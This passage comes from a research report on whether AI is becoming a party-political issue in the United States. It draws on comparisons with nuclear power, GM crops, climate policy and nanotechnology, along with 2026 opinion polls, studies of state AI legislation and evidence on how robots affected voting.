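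The table has only one country in each cell, so its results depend a good deal on how Kitschelt classified each country. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* groups West Germany with Sweden and Switzerland as countries where opponents could delay nuclear power through official channels. In this account, German opponents used the courts and the federal system effectively. Kitschelt thought that other scholars had overrated the courts, since no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a licence to build or operate a reactor. Both claims can be true, because a lawsuit that fails after six years has still added six years of interest payments.

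The theory has also held up only in part. In 1986 the anti-nuclear movement seemed to have succeeded in Sweden and reached a stalemate in West Germany, but Sweden has since kept most of its nuclear capacity and Germany has closed all of its reactors. Institutions seem to explain the opponents' tactics better than the outcome forty years later.

Wider comparisons point to other causes. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined 18 rich democracies before Chernobyl, using statistics and case studies. Political outcomes depended on whether the anti-nuclear movement's goals were viable, on public opinion, on conflict among leaders and on institutions. How much each political condition mattered varied with the movement's demands. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which compares opinion, protest and Green parties across Western Europe, concludes that neither a critical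 public nor large protests are enough to change policy.

If Kitschelt is right about the United States, American opponents of AI will probably rely on lawsuits, hearings and state laws, and cause delay more often than they win outright. These tactics would work better against data centers than against AI models. A reactor could not open without a licence, but a company can train a new model without permission from a local council or a judge.

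### GM crops: restriction without a party divide

European and American farmers got GM crops in the same decade, from many of the same companies. The crops appealed to farmers because they resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller. Shoppers got little visible benefit and faced whatever risk there was.

The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe at a bad time, in autumn 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef. Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned against GM crops, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. European Union governments approved no new GM crops for cultivation or food between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 each member state has been able to opt out of growing GM crops, and most have done so for all or part of their territory.

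European Greens opposed GM crops from the start, but conservatives often joined them. Nicolas Sarkozy's government suspended the cultivation of GM maize in France in 2008, and Germany's agriculture minister, a Bavarian conservative, did the same in 2009. Hungary's 2011 constitution, which the nationalist party Fidesz wrote, commits the country to farming without GM organisms. Left-wing politicians could defend such a ban as protection from corporations, and right-wing politicians could defend it as protection of national farming. Europe therefore restricted GM crops for a quarter of a century without a lasting conflict between its main parties.

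American farmers now plant genetically modified (GM) crops on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and cotton land. Many Americans distrusted GM food, but the rates were similar among Democrats and Republicans, and few politicians built careers on the issue. The fight was mostly about labels. In 2012 Californians narrowly rejected compulsory labelling after its opponents outspent its supporters about five to one. Vermont then passed a labelling law, and in 2016 Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule that had votes from both parties. Leading the Future and its allies are now asking Congress for a national AI law that would likewise override state laws.

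### How climate policy became a party issue

American environmental policy once had wide support in both parties. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 with no votes against, and only one member of the House declined to support them (Guber, 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, co-sponsored another set of amendments in 1990, which 89 senators and 401 representatives voted for. In 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, threw a snowball across the chamber to cast doubt on global warming.

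Guber argues that early support for environmental protection was broad but shallow. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale had warned in 1974 that industry would not willingly accept the costs, and that party differences would return when public attention faded. From 1990 to 1997, conservatives fought what became the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions, objecting to the costs and disputing the science. Conservative foundations and think tanks, which had lost communism as an opponent, saw international environmental rules as a new threat to free markets. Republicans took control of the House in the 1994 elections, and moderates were disappearing from the party.

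The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. By 2013 the average Democrat scored more than 70 points above the average Republican. Voters had also divided. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetimes.

Yet strong disagreement did not make climate change a priority for most people. In 2016, 37% of Americans said they worried about it "a great deal", about the same as in 1989. Democratic politicians can still choose how much to say about it. Inside Climate News' *Are 'Climate Hushers' Lurking in the Democratic Party?* describes an argument in early 2026 over whether Democrats should talk less about climate and more about the cost of living.

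### Do leaders divide the voters?

The climate dispute resembles what Carmines and Stimson (1986) call "issue evolution" in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*. Party leaders take distinct positions. Voters then notice the difference, and those who care about the issue come to like one party more and the other less. Finally, the opinions of the two parties' supporters move apart, partly because some people switch but mostly because new voters replace old ones. Their earlier article, *Issue Evolution, Population Replacement, and Normal Partisan Change*, proposed this as a way for party politics to change without one dramatic election.

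Their test case was racial desegregation. They scored every session of Congress from 1945 to 1980 on its votes about race and compared the scores with 15 national surveys. Republicans in Congress were at first more liberal on race than Democrats. The Senate parties began to change places in 1959, but voters were slow to notice. When a 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for black Americans in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. Perceptions changed sharply around 1964. Party supporters' opinions continued to diverge through the 1970s, when race was less prominent in the news.

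Carmines and Stimson then tested how well each step predicted the next. As a benchmark, they predicted the gap between the two parties' supporters from its own past alone. Adding Senate votes from four years earlier reduced the unexplained variation by 11%, and adding House votes from two years earlier as well brought the reduction to 34%. Adding instead how people with strong views on race felt about the two parties reduced it by 57%. Once the model included those feelings, the votes in Congress did not improve the prediction. That is what one would expect if leaders affect voters' loyalties only by changing how voters feel about the parties.

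The statistics are less secure than they look. Carmines and Stimson had to assume that perceptions did not change between elections, and they already had reason to expect a four-year delay when they fitted it. The change they describe also didn't begin entirely with leaders. The Senate changed in 1959 because voters had replaced several northern Republicans with liberal Democrats, and President Kennedy embraced the civil rights movement's programme only in 1963, after the movement had campaigned for years. If AI followed the same timetable, a clear split in Congress in 2026 would appear among voters in about 2030, but one case is a poor guide to timing.

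Political leaders cannot create a division whenever they like. Carmines and Stimson compare the process to natural selection, in which politicians offer many issues and voters ignore nearly all of them. The few issues that catch on seem inevitable afterwards, but are "almost unknowable" in advance.

Research on climate change has tested the role of leaders more directly. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) found that Democrats and Republicans differed more over the environment than over nearly a dozen other subjects in Gallup's surveys, including health care and illegal immigration. On global warming, they were divided along party lines only among people who claimed some understanding of the issue. If information alone shaped opinion, better-informed Democrats and Republicans should have moved closer together. Guber argues that people who follow an issue also learn their party's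 position on it.

People may pay even more attention to the party they dislike. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Scepticism about climate science followed signals from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, and they argue that Republicans were reacting against Democrats. The polls cannot show whether the signals caused the scepticism, because politicians speak more about the climate when other events have put it in the news. To get better evidence, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. If they are right, Obama and Harris's calls for public oversight of AI could make some Republicans less willing to support such oversight.

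### The conflict over nanotechnology that never came

In the 2000s, nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed likely to cause a conflict like the one over GM crops. Companies were putting it into sunscreen, clothing and sports equipment while scientists were still studying whether inhaling the particles was harmful. Some researchers expected public support to grow as people became familiar with the technology, because the few who knew about it mostly approved.

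Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested that expectation in an experiment reported in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, in print 2009). In December 2006 they surveyed 1,862 Americans online. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as cheaper energy and better medical treatment, and one on possible risks, such as toxic particles and invisible surveillance devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

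The researchers also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect established authority and dislike interference with markets, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and collective responsibility.

| Group | Average without the two paragraphs | Average with them |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
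| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The balanced text barely changed the overall average but moved people with different values in opposite directions. Among people who had not read it, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of the rest. However, those familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, and learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who aren't easily worried were more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

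The division was small. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians ended up 0.24 points apart on a scale from 1 to 4, and both groups still leaned slightly towards the benefits. Liberals and conservatives diverged to a statistically significant degree, but Democrats and Republicans did not.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, nonetheless warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM crops, though they added that conflict was not inevitable. The conflict never came. No major party adopted a position on nanotechnology, and no mass movement formed. The experiment had shown how people would react if prompted to think about the subject, but hardly anybody prompted them. Nanotechnology had no reactor for neighbours to blockade and no well-known victims, and most people who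 used it in sunscreen did not know it was there. AI no longer has that protection, because people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

Kahan and Rejeski describe another experiment that is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid a party conflict over AI. When people read arguments from fictional experts, they tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever that expert's position. When experts with each set of values appeared on both sides, the views of people with different values moved closer together. The present American debate has something of this mixture, since Sanders and Bannon are both critics of AI, but it would lose it if one party's critics fell silent.

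### Values and material interests

If values alone can divide people over a paragraph of text, leaders may be less important than issue evolution implies. Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their rejection of evolution. Opinion on climate change also responded to differences in what politicians said over time, between countries and in an experiment. Some disputes about science, such as the one over evolution, apparently rest on beliefs that people hold without prompting from politicians, but the dispute over climate change does not.

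Values also explain the timing poorly, because Americans did not become individualists between 1990, when Inhofe co-sponsored a clean-air law, and 2013. But values do help explain which side each party took and why its supporters went along so readily. When a Republican politician says that environmental rules threaten free markets, many Republican voters are already inclined to believe it.

Material interests are a more plausible explanation for the conflict over climate policy. Limits on emissions threaten coal, oil and gas companies, their workers and the states that depend on them. Guber suggests that similar left-right divisions may be a trend among rich democracies with high emissions per person and large fossil fuel reserves. Australia, for example, has one of the deepest party divides on climate. She also warns against reducing the whole dispute to self-interest, because people differ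 in their attitudes to risk and in the kind of society they want.

Nuclear power fits the economic explanation less well. Some scholars argued that France protected its nuclear programme from protesters because it had no strong oil companies to supply its energy, while the United States had an energy industry powerful enough to defend its own interests. Kitschelt replied that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, yet both retreated from nuclear power. GM crops are also hard to explain this way, since European and American seed companies had similar reasons to want the crops approved.

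These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Interests can give politicians a reason to take a side, and values can make voters receptive. But the comparison between 1990 and 2013 suggests that neither divided the parties over climate until politicians and the organisations around them began to fight over the issue. For AI, the most worrying development would be an economic cost that falls mainly on one party's supporters, because it would give that party's leaders a lasting reason to oppose the other side.

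### Which conditions went together

The table gives a rough judgement of each case. "Concentrated costs" means that the technology, or restrictions on it, threatened an identifiable group with a large loss.

| Case | Concentrated costs | Main parties on opposite sides | Lasting organisations | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, West Germany | Present: residents near sites | Present from 1986 to 2011 | Present: the Greens | All reactors closed by 2023 |
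| Nuclear power, Sweden | Present: residents near sites | Present from the mid-1970s | Present: existing parties | A phase-out that governments later abandoned |
| Nuclear power, France | Present: residents near sites | Mostly absent | Partly present | A large nuclear programme |
| Nuclear power, United States | Present: residents near sites | Mostly absent | Partly present | New orders stopped, then support from both parties |
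| GM crops, Europe | Mostly absent: risks spread over all shoppers | Mostly absent | Present: environmental groups | Very little cultivation |
| GM crops, United States | Mostly absent | Absent | Partly present | Wide cultivation and a weak label |
| Climate policy, United States | Present: fossil fuel producers | Present from the 1990s | Present on both sides | Unresolved |
| Nanotechnology, United States | Absent | Absent | Absent | No broad conflict |

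Concentrated costs, opposed parties and lasting organisations appear together in three cases: nuclear power in West Germany and Sweden, and climate policy in the United States. Nuclear power also brought concentrated costs in France and the United States but no deep party divide, so such costs were not enough by themselves.

Three out of eight is a poor base rate for forecasting because these are well-known disputes, and scholars study controversial technologies far more often than accepted ones. The cases also aren't independent. Four concern nuclear power, and protesters from French Alsace worked closely with those at Wyhl. The table leaves out many possible causes. Even five yes-or-no conditions would allow 32 combinations, so eight cases could not show what most of them lead to. Another researcher might reasonably change several of the "partly present" and "mostly absent" entries.

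Public unease about a technology does not always divide political parties, as Americans' distrust of GM food shows. European governments have restricted GM crops for decades without such a division, so the strength of future AI regulation is not a reliable measure of how polarized the issue has become.

A technology that has caused little political conflict for decades can still become a political issue. In vitro fertilisation alarmed many religious leaders when the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, but it later became a routine treatment. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and clinics suspended treatment. Within weeks Alabama's Republican legislature passed a law to protect the clinics, and Democrats across the country were campaigning on the issue as part of the much older conflict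 over abortion.

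## Are voters and lawmakers dividing by party over AI?

Many Americans in both main parties are uneasy about AI, and Democrats are more uneasy than Republicans. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too quickly" and only 8% "too slowly". Among Democrats, 76% answered "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked how serious AI's risks were. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

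The gap between the parties is nearly the same in both polls, at 22 points in one and 24 in the other. The polls differ in how alarmed a person must be to give the answer. Someone who dislikes chatbots in schools can call the pace of AI too quick without thinking the risks very serious. Just over half of Republicans call the pace too quick, but fewer than a third call the risks very serious, so a journalist could truthfully report either a majority in both parties or a partisan gap.

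### How much of the disagreement is about party?

Polls like these allow a rough calculation of party sorting. For a yes-or-no answer and two parties of equal size, the share of the variation in opinion that party explains is

(*d* / 2)² / (*m* × (1 − *m*))

where *d* is the gap between the parties and *m* is the average of their two percentages. The table applies this to the two polls above and to *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September. The last of these names no pollster, so it deserves less weight. The 2015 Gallup question on global warming is there for comparison.

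| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Variation that party explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | Under 1% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 5% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 6% |
| Global warming will happen in my lifetime (2015) | 89% | 37% | 29% |
| I disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% | 46% |

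Americans divide by party far more over who runs AI policy than over what the policy should be. But the last row overstates Republican enthusiasm. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI and 42% were unsure, while 77% approved of his performance as president. The calculation also leaves out independents. Including them would probably lower most of these figures, because their answers tend to fall between the two parties'.

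According to Labow, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The parties diverged on minimising environmental harm and on competition with other countries. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes another September poll in which Americans had grown more concerned about AI's effect on the environment. These findings are compatible, since people can share a worry about water and electricity but disagree about whether the government should make it a high priority.

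### The trend, and who gets the blame

The party gap predates the current debate. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 and found that Democrats were already more supportive of regulation (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025).

Opinions of the companies have changed faster. Axios (2026) reported that in 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points, and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In between, Trump returned to office and several technology leaders allied themselves with him. Some Democrats may have come to distrust OpenAI for that reason without changing their minds about AI itself.

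Some of the Democrats' concern may also come from being out of power, as it does with the economy. Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, so a Democrat who rates AI as a grave problem may rate nearly every issue that way.

Voters have not settled on a party to trust with AI. In September 2026 four pollsters asked about this and got three different answers:

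- In a New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans had a small edge, as Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on 15 September.
- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.
- In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, Democrats led by 42% to 29%.

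Question wording explains part of the difference. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, as 13% did, and this probably pushed some other doubters into choosing a party. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was also almost the same as their 12-point lead on control of the House in the same poll, so it may mostly reflect the party's general popularity that month. Opinions on AI also look unsettled, since 16% of voters had no view on it, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the six other issues. The Times/Siena result is harder to explain. Its small edge may be a matter of timing, since most of the interviews probably came before Trump's public quarrel with the AI companies, but ordinary sampling error could also account for it.

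### Age, sex and the issues people raise themselves

Age and sex divide opinion on AI differently from party. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reviews studies in which younger people were more optimistic about AI than older people, and men were more confident in it than women. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of seven countries in which support for regulation rose with age but did not differ between the sexes. Older Americans lean Republican, so age works against party sorting by giving Republicans many voters who favour rules. Any difference between the sexes would reinforce party sorting, because women lean Democratic.

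Few Americans bring up AI unprompted. Every month Gallup asks them to say in their own words what the country's most important problem is. The category "advancement of computers/technology", where answers about AI would most naturally fall, never rose above 1% between March and September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. This is a demanding test, and it can miss some concern about AI. A person who fears losing work to a chatbot might answer "unemployment", although that category also drew only 1% in September.

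AI registers more strongly as a public concern when pollsters supply a list of issues. Gizmodo described a spring 2026 survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other, overtaking guns, climate change and abortion. Even so, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on the eve of the November elections that the economy and living costs were still well ahead of AI. The same article cited a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data center in their own community. People evidently react more strongly to a proposed data center nearby than to AI in general.

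### Democrats use AI more and have begun to fear it more

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but they also use it more at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys from 2024 and 2025 that asked 17,369 American workers, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role?" In the spring of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans said they used it at least a few times a week. By the end of 2025, the figures were 27.8% and 22.5%.

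Bloom and Makridis found that, across the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI often. Allowing for education shrank the gap to 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. When the comparison also allowed for occupation, industry and personal characteristics, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often. In the sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a degree, and graduates tend to have the office jobs in which AI is most useful. Brookings found a matching geographical pattern, with AI most relevant to work in urban areas, and, like Bloom and Makridis, warned against attributing it to ideology.

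This is evidence against the idea that Americans are adopting or rejecting AI to show party loyalty, as some did with face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The evidence is weaker for independents, because Bloom and Makridis assigned them to the party they had most recently named and dropped those who had never named one.

Fear of job loss has followed a different course. In surveys up to the end of 2025, 14.1% of Democratic workers and 13.1% of Republican workers thought it somewhat or very likely that technology or AI would eliminate their own job in the next five years, a difference that is not statistically significant. In a revised version of the paper, Bloom and Makridis report a gap of 4.2 points in the first quarter of 2026, which differences in education and work do not explain as they do the gap in AI use. That gap is large, given that only about one worker in seven expects to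 lose a job this way.

Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may have begun to diverge faster than people's circumstances. This would be expected if Democrats and Republicans were hearing different things from politicians and the media, although the surveys did not measure what they heard. A result from a single quarter could also be a fluke. If the party gap is real, it should appear again in later surveys. Among workers in general, Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share who worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete had risen by seven points in a year, to 27%.

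### Whom do people expect AI to hurt?

People's political response to AI may depend less on fears for their own jobs than on their beliefs about who will gain and who will lose from it. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues studied these beliefs using a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked whether AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people whose answers to many questions follow similar patterns.

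The method produced four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, while "Substituters" expect it to replace them. "Skeptics" doubt the promised effects or have no firm view of them, and "Uncertains" do not know what to expect. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) reports that the groups differ in their policy preferences and in how they vote. Substituters favour taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers prefer policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job.

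Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines and that politicians could easily exploit them. The second conclusion is better supported. The Substituters want to tax automation, a demand of the American left, and to restrict immigration, a demand of the right, so Bernie Sanders could appeal to them with the tax and Josh Hawley with the immigration restrictions. The survey can't show whether beliefs about AI affected people's choice of party or the reverse, and it took place more than a year before Trump's second term began.

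Politicians may not share their voters' beliefs about how AI will affect the economy. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in what they expected AI to do to companies, consumers and workers, and that these differences extended to their views on policy. Politicians who misjudge what voters fear could give a rival a chance to win those voters.

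### How AI bills become partisan

State lawmakers passed many of the first American AI laws with votes from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examine why, and whether this bipartisan support will last. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and wrote four case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan. The examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from their study.

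| Trigger | How it can divide the parties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competing definitions of the problem | Each party sees a different harm | One party describes biased hiring software as discrimination, and the other describes a ban on it as red tape |
| Preferred policy tools | Agreement on a harm breaks down over the remedy | Both parties accept a warning label, but only one accepts fines |
| Participation by interest groups | Organised lobbies bring existing alliances with them | Unions support a bill and business associations oppose it |
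| Placement of the issue | A bill goes to a committee where the parties already fight | A bill on AI in lending becomes a civil rights bill |

The last trigger can also work in reverse. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area where a bill will cause the least trouble. For instance, a sponsor who wants to regulate faked images might write a bill about sexual images of children, because legislators in both parties would find it hard to oppose. Sponsors had plenty of freedom to do this in the early years because neither party owned the issue, AI was disrupting industries with allies in both parties, and lawmakers deferred to nonpartisan experts.

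Lawmakers now have less room to act on AI without dividing by party. AI became tied to issues already associated with one party or the other, lobbying became better coordinated, and debate moved from mild early measures to stronger ones. This account fits the founding of Leading the Future and the fight over whether federal law should override state laws. But Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, so its money could just as easily divide Democrats among themselves as divide them from Republicans.

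The study has two weaknesses as evidence of how partisan AI has become. Its 129 respondents are fewer than 2% of American state legislators, and legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Its case studies also cover only laws that passed, which leaves out bills that died in party-line votes, where the triggers would be strongest.

### Would more political argument bring people into the streets?

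Opinions that divide by party have little effect on politics if nobody acts on them. In October and early November 2024, the three-country petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues tested whether a politician's argument about AI would make people more willing to act. A control group of 3,304 people read no statement, and everyone else read one by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised protection, and the balanced one combined the two. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the statements.

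In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change, in percentage points, among people who read each statement.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits only two of the three statements. The pessimistic one, which most resembles the message of a campaign against AI, made people more likely to want government action and no less willing to sign a petition. It did not make them more willing to sign either, which is still discouraging for campaigners. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% went to the petition website and did so. Of those who signed,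 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues argue that political messages made opinion less polarized, because each message mostly moved people who had started out on the other side. But opinion became more polarized among people over 65, people not in work, education or training, and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. Some differences will appear by chance when researchers compare many subgroups, but the group with highly exposed jobs could grow.

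The experiment provides limited evidence about party conflict for two reasons. Its statements carried no party label, so participants were not told which side an argument came from. Research on climate change suggests that much of a message's effect comes from the label. The effects were also brief. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences. In a campaign, by contrast, people would hear the message repeatedly for months, along with opponents' replies.

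### Other countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to compare pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level. Because these features varied at random, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

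People chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. This preference was about four times as strong as the preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which does not help campaigners who want a treaty.

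Left-right ideology made no difference to people's choices or to their general support for regulation. Their perception of AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally mattered much more. But the analysis pooled seven countries in which "left" and "right" mean different things, so a partisan divide over AI in one of them could disappear in the average. In German data from June 2023, Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements on AI did depend on political alignment, measured by how people intended to vote.

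Politicians in many countries already divide by party over AI, at least over its effect on work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to classify those about AI and jobs. Such speeches were well below 1% of the total even in 2026. In speeches that took a view of AI's effect on work, radical-left politicians called it a threat about nine times in ten, while liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right called it an opportunity roughly 80% to 86% of the time. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally.

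In these parliaments the radical right mostly sided with business-friendly conservatives on AI, which is surprising because its voters include many workers whose jobs machines could do. If AI became an important issue in Europe, voters would therefore hear a fairly ordinary argument between left and right. In the United States, by contrast, Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley have attacked the AI industry from the right. Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more positive about AI than parties in opposition, even after allowing for ideology, so some positions that look principled may change when a party wins power.

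### What would show that sorting is hardening?

Americans are dividing by party over AI, but still only slightly on most policy questions. The division is much stronger in judgements of Trump and is growing in judgements of AI companies. Lawmakers seem to be more divided than voters, as the theory of issue evolution predicts, though it also allows for the process to stop at this stage.

Polls that repeat the same question over time would give the clearest evidence of a partisan divide over AI. If 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly, party would explain about 26% of the variation in answers, close to the figure for global warming in 2015. Even a steep rise in concern would not count as evidence of a divide if it happened in both parties together. A wider gap in approval of Trump's AI policy would not count either, because almost any question about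 Trump divides the parties.

If the party gap over AI became widest among people who follow the issue, as it did over global warming, voters would probably be learning their party's position. A gap of a year or more in the job losses that the parties' supporters expect, among people with the same education and kind of work, would also suggest this. Magistro's next project, described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, could help detect such changes. It will use four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months to compare how beliefs change among supporters of different parties. In state legislatures, the equivalent sign would be party-line votes on the kinds of bills that used to pass easily, such as those on faked images or chatbots for children.

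The hardest test of whether the present gap will last will come if the presidency changes party in January 2029. If Democrats then became relaxed about AI and Republicans alarmed, the gap would have been mostly about which party held the presidency. If Democrats stayed more worried than Republicans under a Democratic president, AI would have become part of what divides the parties.

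## Could job losses give the conflict a lasting base?

A division over AI would be more likely to survive a change of president if it were based on a social group whose members knew they had lost work or income to the technology, or had gained from it. Factory workers once formed a similar base for labour parties. They shared workplaces, neighbourhoods and grievances, and their unions helped turn this common experience into votes.

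### From an exposed job to a vote

Several things have to happen before a machine that can do someone's job changes how that person votes.

A job is "exposed" when AI could do a good part of it, but exposure doesn't always cause a loss. An accountant who uses AI to finish the week's work by Wednesday may take on more clients and earn more. People can also react to losses they only expect, though they tend to expect them to happen to someone else. In a survey published in 2016, two-thirds of Americans thought machines would do much of today's human work within fifty years, but about four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist.

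Job losses can give the conflict a lasting base only if the people who lose out blame AI. A graduate who gets no interviews usually can't tell whether the employer is using AI, cutting costs or hiring somebody else, and may blame immigrants, the government or bad luck. A political candidate also has to offer a remedy that those people believe in and care about more than taxes, abortion or the price of food.

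Only some workers whose jobs are exposed to AI will lose out or expect to, fewer will blame AI, and fewer still will change their vote because of it. Of 1,000 workers, for example, 300 might have highly exposed jobs, 100 might lose out or expect to, 50 might blame AI and 10 might change their vote. Ten votes in a thousand could decide a close election but could not sustain a party.

### What industrial robots did to elections

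The best evidence on this process comes from industrial robots, which spread through American and European factories from the 1990s. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, investigated whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency in 2016. The available counts cover industries rather than places, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

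If 20% of an area's workers made cars, and car factories added five robots per thousand workers, the car industry would add 1 to the area's exposure. For 3,108 counties, Frey and colleagues compared the rise in exposure from 2011 to 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016.

Counties with high exposure to robots (at the 75th percentile) swung towards Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than counties with low exposure (at the 25th). But counties with many robots also tend to have fewer graduates and higher unemployment. When Frey and colleagues allowed for such differences and compared only counties in the same state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points. Some recent local shock might still have affected both robot adoption and votes, so they also predicted exposure from each area's industries in 1980. This raised the gap to about 0.9 points. A similar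 check using robot adoption in ten European countries was too imprecise to be useful for comparing counties within states.

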